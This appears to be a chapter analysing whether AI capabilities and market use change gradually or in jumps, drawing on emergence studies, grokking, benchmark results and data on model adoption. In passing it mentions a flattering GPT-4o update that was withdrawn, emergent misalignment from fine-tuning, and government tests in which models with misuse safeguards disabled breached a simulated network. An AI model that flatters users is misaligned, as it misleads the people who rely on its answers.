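A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task 0.5 per cent of the time, and raising its accuracy to 99 per cent per step raises its success rate to 61 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues combine this effect with the smooth fall in loss as models grow. If the loss per step is ℓ, the accuracy per step is p = e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all L steps right is e^(−Lℓ). For illustration, the loss in the table starts at 0.16 and halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

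| Model size | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Success, 5 steps | Success, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 85% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 92% | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 96% | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The last column looks like a long failure followed by a rapid rise, although nothing in the table is discontinuous. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.5 per cent success rate will fail every question on a 100-question test about 60 per cent of the time, so it will usually appear to lack the ability.

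Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether arithmetic ability appears suddenly in GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the answers by accuracy, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they instead counted how many symbols in the same answers were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got some problems exactly right, more often than chance.

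Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests by many contributors. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible emergence. More than 92 per cent of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give credit only for an exact match or only for ranking the right option first. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when Schaeffer's team scored the probabilities it gave to the options. The team also produced jumps in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

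This is a good argument against reading a jump in a test score as a sudden reorganisation inside the model. It matters less for fitness, because users often score answers harshly too. Someone who needs a sum gains nothing from an answer with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Where only complete success is useful, the model's usefulness does jump, even though its accuracy per step rises gradually.

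The steepness also affects how selection could act. Near 99 per cent accuracy per step, an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point raises success on a 50-step task by about three points, which users might notice. Improving from 90 to 91 per cent raises it only from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, so selection based only on completed tasks could hardly distinguish the better model. Selection on shorter tasks can reward this early progress, much as a partly evolved eye can be useful before it gives sharp vision.

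### Thresholds that survive a change of scoring

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, finding that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was close to guessing. But they did not think harsh scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long chain of steps to get right.

Such tasks can still have a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of a model's size, and a test that shows only whether that score has passed a threshold τ. The test result jumps if τ is nearly the same for all the questions, but rises gradually if the questions vary in difficulty, because the hidden score then passes their thresholds at different model sizes. The book therefore treats a claim of emergence as stronger when it still holds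 under a different scoring method, subset of questions and prompt, and when someone has found a mechanism for it.

One set of jumps persisted when researchers changed the score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots scores on multiple-choice exams against the model's loss in general training rather than its size. Accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then rose. The probability of the right answer showed the same pattern, as did the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), which Schaeffer and colleagues had used on LaMDA.

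This experiment found a bend in the curve rather than a break, so two models on either side of the bend with almost the same loss could still have almost the same score. Where the loss is high, the landscape is flat and selection for exam performance has nothing to act on. Scores start to rise only when something else has brought the loss down far enough. General training does this for developers, since it lowers the loss whether or not the exam score changes.

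### The same recipe with a different random seed

A graph of capability against size usually has one trained model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. For one task, addition, they used 200 seeds at each size. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers of 40 digits.

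At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose that failed runs score 0, successful ones score 90, and a slightly larger network raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent. The average score rises from 36 to 54, while the most common score goes from 0 to 90. A researcher who trains one network of each size may see a jump, a steady rise or a fall, depending on luck.

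Zhao and colleagues could pick out seeds whose scores rose almost steadily with size and seeds whose scores jumped. They used two measures from BIG-Bench, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls linearity and breakthroughness. One change was abrupt across all the seeds. No network could handle longer numbers until it had at least three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Some runs were highly successful as soon as networks reached that size, but most still failed, so the minimum size for learning a skill can be well below the size at which a single run is likely to show it.

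Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with the largest loss on any symbol in the answer, which changes continuously with the network's probabilities. The results still fell into two groups, so the split is not an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

Training large language models from scratch 80 times was too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and retrained the whole model on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most of the 80 copies of the model with half a billion weights scored near zero, because they did not answer in the required form. At 10 per cent, one group scored near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every copy scored around 25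 per cent or better. A model with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached the guessing score when exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mix.

This experiment mostly tests whether a damaged model relearns how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is a modest capability. But it does show that some copies of a model can have a capability that others lack, even when their training losses form a single smooth cluster. A developer who watched only the training loss would have had no sign that some copies could take the exam and others could not.

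Results don't always become more predictable as networks get larger. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The English rule turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the other turns it into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" On sentences where the rules give different questions, networks with three layers clustered at about 70 per cent accuracy. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent because they had learned the English rule, but some scored 0 because they had learned the other rule just as consistently.

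This is the most direct evidence so far that the landscape of recipes is rugged, because two runs can have the same recipe in every respect a developer chooses and still differ completely in a skill. How much this harms selection depends on what the next generation inherits. Copying a successful network's weights passes on the skill with certainty, but reusing its recipe gives only the same chance of success that the failed runs had, so the recipe's good result is not heritable. Developers can make up for this by training more than once. If 30 per cent of runs succeed, five runs will include at least one success 83 per cent of the time. Repeated training is affordable for small models but not for the largest ones, and nobody has trained enough of those to know how often their skills depend on the seed.

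### Grokking

Abilities can also appear late and quickly within one training run. The best-known case is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022. They trained a small Transformer on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In addition modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 is 13, because 110 is 97 more than 13. They trained the network on a random half of the 9,409 (97 × 97) possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training sum correctly but failed the others, as if it had memorised a table. Much later, with no change in the data or settings, it began to answer the unseen sums and eventually got nearly all of them right.

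Training can continue after the network answers every training sum correctly, because the loss is still above zero. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent, the answer counts as correct, but its loss is 0.51. Raising the probability to 99 per cent cuts the loss to 0.01. The weights therefore keep changing, and developers usually add weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that aren't needed.

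In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined what such a network learns. For each of a few whole numbers k, the network represents a number x as the angle 2πkx/97 on a circle. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, and subtracting 97 from the sum leaves the angle unchanged. This method works for every sum, including sums that were not in the network's training data. They proposed measuring the strength of this pattern inside the network to track progress that the test score does not show.

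In the most striking example from 2022, which used division instead of addition, the network mastered the training half within about 1,000 steps, showed little sign of generalising until about 100,000, and was nearly perfect on the other half only at close to a million. The rise looks sudden because the graph gives each tenfold increase in steps the same width. It took hundreds of thousands of small changes to the weights, so it doesn't show that any one small change had a large effect.

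*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tests more directly for abrupt change. It tracks several measures of a small model during training, including the length of the words it writes and the range of its vocabulary, and finds that they change abruptly at the same point. These measures are continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have created the breaks. However, the model is tiny by current standards, and larger models learn to form words very early in training.

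### Misaligned regions of low loss

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (October 2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues explain grokking by building on the paths of low loss between trained networks. All the weight settings that keep the loss on a given set of examples below some limit form a region. The training sums define one region and the unseen sums define another, and a network does well on both where the regions overlap. They argue that in grokking, training first brings the network into the part of the training region outside the overlap. The training loss keeps falling slightly as the weights move through this region, until they reach the overlap and the network can do the unseen sums.

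They first checked that networks that have learned the task are connected. They found paths between pairs of separately trained networks along which the loss never exceeded 0.0015 and accuracy never fell below 99.85 per cent. Ten repetitions gave similar results. They conjecture that all the good solutions form one connected region.

Tian and colleagues then changed only how they divided the sums, keeping the network, the training method and the amount of data the same. Since x + y equals y + x, most sums have a mirror image. In a random division, about half the test sums have their mirror image in the training half. The new division kept every sum in the same half as its mirror image, with 4,705 sums in one half and 4,704 in the other. With this division, grokking did not occur with any of ten random seeds. When the researchers split some pairs again, grokking gradually returned as the share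 of pairs kept together fell towards 70 per cent.

This is probably because the new training half contains less information. A random half of the sums includes at least one member of about three-quarters of the mirror pairs. The new half has the same number of examples but covers only half of the pairs. Earlier researchers had argued that grokking requires a minimum number of training examples. Tian and colleagues add that examples count for less when they repeat each other.

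Their experiment also weakens two other explanations. Some researchers had linked grokking to sudden spikes in the training loss, but here the spikes occurred without grokking. The circular pattern also began to form, though much more weakly than in networks that grok, so a researcher using it to track progress would have seen some even though the test score was not improving.

The geometric part of the account is harder to test. A network that has memorised its training sums is by definition inside the training region and outside the other one, so "misalignment" partly restates that memorisation is possible. The more informative claim is that no choice of settings will produce grokking once the regions coincide. Tian and colleagues can't measure regions in a space with so many dimensions, so they trained networks on x^y modulo 1997 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay,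 and increased the range of x and y from 97 to 1,997 numbers. As the data grew, runs that only memorised became rarer and finally disappeared, and runs that learned both halves together became more common. This is consistent with the regions coming to coincide, but no run in that series showed grokking at any size, so the series doesn't show that grokking disappears.

If the account is right, grokking resembles a population drifting along a fitness ridge until a better form is within reach. Along the ridge, performance on the training examples barely changes, while performance on other examples changes greatly. Tian and colleagues regard grokking as a warning that the network has too little training data. It is therefore an uncertain guide to commercial language models, which developers train on enormous collections of text.

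### Jumps between released models

Much larger models have recently gone from almost complete failure to success on some tests within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to play without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent and the best scored 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September and describes it as a step change. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 per cent in November. All these figures are for the standard setup.

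The scoring makes progress look more sudden. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a model's score on each level is the square of its efficiency compared with a human player's. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1 per cent, not 10. If the model needs 20, it scores 25 per cent. But ARC Prize observes that the strongest models tend either to understand a game and play it about as efficiently as people do, or not to understand it. Much of the rise therefore comes from the number of games the models understand, which squaring doesn't affect.

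The jump from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra looks less exceptional as a change in odds, the ratio of success to failure. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds rose 20-fold between those two models, after rising 21-fold between GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier gain was only about 7 percentage points because it began so close to zero.

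The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an even sharper contrast in hacking. Its hardest test is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both newer models, with their safeguards against misuse switched off, succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before a technical fault stopped the 12th, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12.

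With so few runs, the true change in success rate could be smaller than from 0 to 100 per cent. A model with a 76 per cent chance of success would succeed in 11 out of 11 attempts about 5 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, it could have had a 22 per cent chance of success and would have failed every time about as often. In an attack with 50 independent steps, a 22 per cent success rate corresponds to 97.0 per cent accuracy per step, and a 76 per cent success rate to 99.5 per cent. Real attacks allow retries, so the steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement in reliability could produce the contrast AISI saw.

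Results like these are now common, and they leave little doubt that single capabilities can arrive quickly from one product generation to the next. They are much weaker evidence on whether small changes to a model bring small changes in what it can do, because outsiders don't know how much OpenAI changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Steady indices

Broad measures of capability have risen more evenly. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests by estimating an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each test, so that the expected score is

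1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A steady rise in C can produce a jump in the score on any one test. With a slope of 2, five models whose abilities differ from the test's difficulty by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 points would score about 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent, so the middle two of four equal steps on the index take the score from 12 to 88 per cent.

The index has the opposite bias to a single test, because it can climb evenly even if each ability arrives abruptly. It combines tests of different difficulty, so scores on some of them are always rising. Two models can also have the same index score but differ in ways users care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index, but reports that most of the feedback on Astra was negative because it often misjudges what users want.

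METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR reported in 2025 that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a model makes an error on a share ε of its steps, its success rate falls to half after about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps when ε is 1 per cent and 139 when it is 0.5 per cent. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Success on a task of 50 steps would rise from under 2 per cent to 78 per cent as the error rate fell from 8 to 0.5 per cent, which takes four doublings of the horizon, or 28 months at the pace METR reported.

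By this measure, the improvement AISI found was fast. To raise its chance of success from 22 to 76 per cent, a model must cut its error rate per step to less than a fifth, whatever the number of steps. That is about two and a half doublings, or 17 months at METR's 2025 pace, but OpenAI released the two models only eight weeks apart. Either reliability was improving much faster by 2026, or the newer model had gained a skill that helped with many steps at once. So all-or-nothing scoring explains part of the jump in hacking, but something in the models must also have changed quickly.

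### Jumps after a small update

A small edit to a model can have a large effect on its success. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra repaired a Qwen model by changing 0.016 per cent of its weights, or about 130,000 out of 0.8 billion. The Qwen model's score on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The share of problems on which it repeated itself until it ran out of space fell from 93 to 33 per cent.

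The edit mostly removed this fault. The unedited Qwen model already scored between 44 and 52 per cent with its long-form reasoning mode switched off, which is the default setting. When GPT-6 Astra edited a small Google model that rarely got into loops, the score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. The landscape around the Qwen model therefore has a steep slope in one mode, but there is no sign that the edit would help much in the mode most people would use. A much stronger model also chose which weights to edit, so the change was not random.

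Settings outside the weights can have effects just as large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when its private reasoning was kept from one action to the next and older parts of the game were summarised instead of deleted. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup it scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning, 17.5 with low effort, 38.6 with medium and 62.7 with the maximum, with a valley at low effort. In a setup that preserved the model's reasoning, every level scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, so the change from no reasoning to low effort, which halved the score in the standard setup, had little effect.

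These setups also complicate comparisons between models. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6, but the higher score comes from the setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, the gap is about 55 points instead of 92.

The leaderboard also includes several minor releases, which are closer to the small changes that a test of continuity needs. xAI's Grok scored as follows on three generations of the ARC tests.

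| Model | Released (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 16 July | 87.2% | 52.6% | 0.32% |
| Grok 4.6 | 11 August | 87.5% | 67.1% | 2.11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |

The updates barely changed the score on the oldest test. On the next test the score rose and then fell, and on the newest it rose about sevenfold and then fivefold. An observer who saw only one column could call the same updates trivial, erratic or dramatic, depending on the column. The scores of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash changed less between its September release and an October update, rising from 72.9 to 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and from 3.3 to 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. None of these updates produced a contrast like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

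But a version number doesn't show how much a developer changed, so even these are weak tests. Together with the fine-tuning experiments, in which emergent misalignment mostly grew gradually, they suggest that small updates usually change capability gradually too, but occasionally have large effects when they add or remove a fault that affects most answers. The sample is small and far from random, since people write about updates that surprise them. Developers score many intermediate versions of their models before choosing one to release, and those private records would be much better evidence than any public leaderboard.

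## Whether a slightly better model wins slightly more use

A gain in capability helps a model spread only if people respond by using the model more or building new models from it. There is evidence of both on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million of these models with methods from evolutionary biology.

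People who publish a model often record which model it was made from, so Laufer and colleagues could draw family trees. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from Granite 3.1, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were copies with rounded weights. Only two of the 18 were used to make further models. Some other lineages reach nearly 40 generations.

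Laufer and colleagues treated each model's public description, which lists details such as its licence, languages and task, as the equivalent of its DNA. Related models had more similar descriptions than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent had descriptions more similar to each other than to the parent's, which would not be expected if descriptions changed at random.

Suppose that a trait changes in a share m of a parent's children, always to the same new value. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − m, and two siblings match with probability (1 − m)² + m². Siblings match more often than parent and child only if m is more than a half, so changes have to be common as well as directed. At m = 0.8, a child matches its parent 20 per cent of the time and its sibling 68 per cent. Laufer and colleagues found that changes were strongly directed, with licences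 tending to become more permissive and languages narrowing towards English. But licences changed in only 15 per cent of cases, so other traits probably account for most of the resemblance between siblings. Some of it may come from software that fills in descriptions, since about 30 per cent of derived models have documentation marked as automatically generated.

This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that variation in AI is directed, at least for the traits in these descriptions. Laufer and colleagues did not compare weights or test scores, so their results don't show whether slightly better models get slightly more downloads or descendants. They do show that downloads and descendants don't always go together. The model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, which generates pictures, while the most downloaded was a filter that detects explicit images. Many people can use such a filter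 without needing to modify it.

### How keenly users compare models

Economists often describe choices between products with the logit rule, which *PriceBench* (2026) uses to study how AI agents book hotels and *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) counts among the standard models of market share. In its simplest form, if model i has quality qᵢ, its share of use is

exp(βqᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βqⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the models on offer and β measures how strongly users respond to quality. One can derive the rule by supposing that each user has a random personal liking for each model, adds it to the model's quality, and picks the highest total. β is small if these likings vary a lot and large if users nearly agree. With two rivals, the better one gets the following share.

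| Quality gap | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |

A gap of 0.1 between models makes only a small difference to their use when competition is weak, but a very large one when it is keen. The curve is still continuous, so even at β = 50 a sufficiently small improvement wins only a little more use. Whether developers' usual improvements bring small or large gains in use depends on the size of those improvements relative to 1/β.

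Small leads seem to matter much less in ratings based on pairwise preferences. Some leaderboards use Elo ratings, a system from chess, calculated from people's choices between two models' answers. Ignoring ties, a model that leads by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons, or about 51.4 per cent for a 10-point lead. This is the logit rule with a β of about 0.006 per point.

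But a model that wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons may not get 51.4 per cent of use, because few people choose a model afresh for every question. Suppose each buyer runs some comparisons and then adopts whichever model won more. If buyers run about 100 comparisons each, 61 per cent will adopt the better model. The figure rises to 82 per cent with 1,000 comparisons and 99.8 per cent with 10,000. Buyers who take the top model on a public leaderboard will all choose the same one, however small its lead.

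### What happens when a new model appears

The best public data on use come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use hundreds of models and switch between them easily. It measures use in tokens, the words and fragments of words that models read and write. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's figures with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Three of the paper's four authors have posts at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

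Users moved quickly to new models. The ten leading models of December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens that month, up from about 30 per cent in September and none in February, when none of them had been released. But much of a new model's use could come from its predecessor. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of leading models from Google and OpenAI barely changed.

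The simple logit rule cannot produce this pattern. Suppose that an old model has 40 per cent of use, two rivals have 30 per cent each, and a new model enters and takes 40 per cent. Under the rule, all three existing models lose the same proportion of their use, leaving them with 24, 18 and 18 per cent. The Claude launch was closer to leaving them with 0, 30 and 30. A variant called nested logit can account for this. It groups similar products and assumes that people respond more strongly to differences within a group than between groups. β seems to have been high between versions of Claude and low between Claude and its rivals, so a small improvement could displace an older version of Claude without taking much use from other companies' models.

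Many Claude users stayed with Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 Sonnet came out, even though the newer model cost about the same and scored higher on tests. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a research workshop, suggests that trying out a new model may take more effort than it seems to, or that users may have built their software around the old one.

Test scores may also miss what users value. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that use of each of three new models jumped at launch and then settled within a few weeks. Developers used Claude 3.7 more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Claude scored lower on a coding test (60.4 per cent against 72.9) and cost more than twice as much per input token. Google limited use of the early version of Gemini, which may explain part of the difference in use.

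Open models come closer than any of these launches to a small change with everything else held equal, because several companies may run the same model and charge different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one of these companies cuts its price by 10 per cent, use of its service rises by about 12 per cent. When the wait for the first word grows by 10 per cent, use falls by about 1 per cent. These responses are modest. If everyone bought from the cheapest supplier, even a tiny price cut would capture nearly all the use. But the estimates assume a smooth relationship, so they would average out any sudden jumps. They also include requests for which OpenRouter's software, not the user, chose the supplier.

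Use may respond only mildly to small improvements in a model, partly because users need different things. Someone whose translations are already good enough gains little from a slightly better top model. On an index of test scores from 0 to 1, the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but about 90 per cent of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation.

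Individual firms behave much more abruptly than the market as a whole. More than half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and most of the others concentrated over 90 per cent of their use on one model. If firms switch at different times and for different reasons, many all-or-nothing choices can add up to a gradual change in market share.

### Figures from investors and recent market reports

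Investors have also published figures, which need more caution because investors profit when AI companies grow. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) write that in programming even modest changes in quality or speed can shift market share from week to week. Two of the five authors work at the venture capital firm a16z and the other three at OpenRouter. They don't report how much quality changed in those weeks, so their statement can't be used to estimate β.

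Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. They think that the first model to solve a user's problem tends to keep that user. If they are right, two equally good models released a few months apart could end up with very different amounts of use. Less of a model's success would then come from its intrinsic character, so the population would score lower on Godfrey-Smith's S.

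Large companies also seem reluctant to change model providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. These figures apparently come from a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

A small update in October 2026 shows how hard it is to separate a model's quality from the ease of switching to it. DeepSeek's new version of V4.1 Flash scored about five points higher than the old one on ARC-AGI-2. In the week to 1 November, the new version handled 48.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and the old one 14.9 trillion, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, a Chinese trade report. The new version thus had about three-quarters of the two versions' combined use. But it worked through the same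 interface, so developers could move to it without changing their code, and some of this use may reflect how DeepSeek arranged the switch more than what users thought of the new version.

Price can matter more than an ordinary improvement in quality. DoNews also reports that another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, lost about 55 per cent of its use in the week after its free period ended.

The winner also depends on whether one counts tokens or money. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that, by late November, two DeepSeek models had held the top two places by tokens for five weeks. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) describes a close race in spending between two American companies, Google and Anthropic. Google's share of their combined sales rose by more than 10 percentage points in one week,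 to 51.5 per cent, after it launched Gemini 4 Neon. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) points out that these figures cover spending on OpenRouter, not the whole industry.

### Thresholds

Some buyers have no use for a model until it reaches a certain standard. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each customer has a minimum quality and pays only for a model that meets it. The less these minimums vary, the more abruptly total demand rises. Suppose they form a bell curve centred on a model's present quality. Improving the model by 0.01 then wins another 4 per cent of all customers if the standard deviation is 0.1, and another 34 per cent if it is 0.01.

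Replacing a worker can involve a similar threshold. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a person takes one hour to do a task and earns a wage w. An AI system needs k units of computing at a price p, divided by its efficiency γ, and a person must spend v hours checking the result. The firm gives the task to AI if this costs no more than the wage, which means that

k ≤ γ(1 − v)w / p

If the wage is $30, computing costs 50 cents a unit, γ is 1 and checking takes 12 minutes, the firm automates every task that needs up to 48 units. The worker keeps a task that needs 50 units until efficiency rises by just over 4 per cent, when the firm automates it completely. These switches would add up to gradual growth in AI use across an economy whose tasks vary widely, but they could all happen at once in an occupation where everyone does nearly the same task.

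*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) predicts that AI systems will often go almost unused for long periods and then spread rapidly, for instance after a regulator certifies them. Suppose a regulator allows medical software that makes no more than one error in 1,000 cases. A model with 0.9 errors per 1,000 could then win a whole market that is closed to one with 1.1. Testing would make this cutoff less sharp. If the regulator tried each model on 10,000 cases and allowed ten errors, the better model would pass 71 per cent of the time and the worse one 46 per cent. The expected reward would rise fairly smoothly with quality, but each model would still get all of the market or none of it.

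Use of AI can jump even when its value to the buyer barely changes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) considers a firm that can divide work between people and AI in several ways. The cost of each arrangement falls smoothly as AI improves, and the firm switches when another arrangement becomes cheaper. The two arrangements cost the same at the point of switching, so a slightly better model saves the firm almost nothing at first, even if the new arrangement gives AI many more tasks. Further improvements then usually save money faster than before.

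Firms therefore have little reason to reorganise as soon as a model crosses such a point, especially if reorganising is expensive. MIT FutureTech gives the example of a bank that must adapt a chatbot to its own data before using it. If that costs $100,000 and the chatbot saves $1 per conversation, the bank needs 100,000 conversations to break even. Banks with different numbers of customers would adopt the chatbot at different levels of quality, which makes total demand smoother.

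Firms can also automate part of a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm may stop before its AI is accurate enough for full automation and leave the rest of the work to people. If many firms do this, demand will respond to small improvements more gradually than in the all-or-nothing predictions.

### Choosing which model to build on

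A model's fitness also depends on whether developers choose it as the starting point for later models, and a small lead can decide that choice. A company may train several candidates and continue with only one, as Google did when it based the rest of the Gemini 3 family on Gemini 3 Pro. Every later version then descends from the chosen model, whether it led by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

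Luck in testing makes the outcome less certain. Suppose two candidates would answer 80 and 81 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and a company tests them independently on 2,000 questions each. The better candidate will win about 79 per cent of the time. Although each decision is all-or-nothing, over many such decisions a model's chance of having descendants would rise gradually with its quality.

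Users and developers may also want different things. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update even though users in the trial had seemed to like it. A model with secret weights can have millions of users but no fine-tuned descendants on Hugging Face, because outsiders have no weights to start from.

Improvements can still accumulate when developers choose a single winner. A breeder who mates only the fastest horses also applies an all-or-nothing rule, and it works because fast parents tend to have fast foals. But the rule loses variety. If the runner-up is slightly worse overall but much better at one task, its advantage disappears from the lineage unless the developer merges the two models, distils that skill into the winner, or keeps a copy to build on later.

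## Whether a rugged landscape favours design over selection

On a rugged landscape, selection stops at the nearest peak, which may be low. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes Wright's worry about the "innumerable other peaks" that would be higher.

A designer who understands why two changes work together can make both at once, without building the worse version that has only one of them, and so need not stop at the nearest peak. This suggests that the more valleys there are among AI models, the more their good qualities must be due to their designers' foresight rather than to blind selection.

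Arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose an improvement consists of three changes, and each comes in ten versions, only one of which is right. If each right change helps by itself, blind search finds all three in about 30 trials, and a designer who guesses right half the time needs about six. If the changes help only when all three are right, blind search needs about 1,000 trials and the designer about eight. This fitness valley therefore raises the designer's advantage from 5-fold to 125-fold.

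But this assumes that the designer guesses equally well in both cases. Strong interactions also make guessing harder, because the right version of one part depends on the others. If the designer's guesses are right only one time in ten, the advantage disappears.

### What inventors gain from science

The best evidence that foresight still helps when components interact strongly comes from patents. The business scholars Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson treated an invention as a combination of components on a landscape like those of the NK model. They estimated how strongly a patent's components interact from how readily earlier inventors had combined the same kinds of component with others. They measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. In 2001 they reported that inventors who combined highly interdependent components tended to do worse, as expected for a search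 on a rugged landscape.

*Science as a Map in Technological Search* (2004), by Fleming and Sorenson, examines whether inventors who drew on scientific research did better. Science helped most when an invention's components interacted strongly. Fleming and Sorenson suggest that it leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, rules out hopeless ones, and encourages people to continue after early failures. This encouragement matters for crossing a valley, where the first attempts are worse than what the inventor already had.

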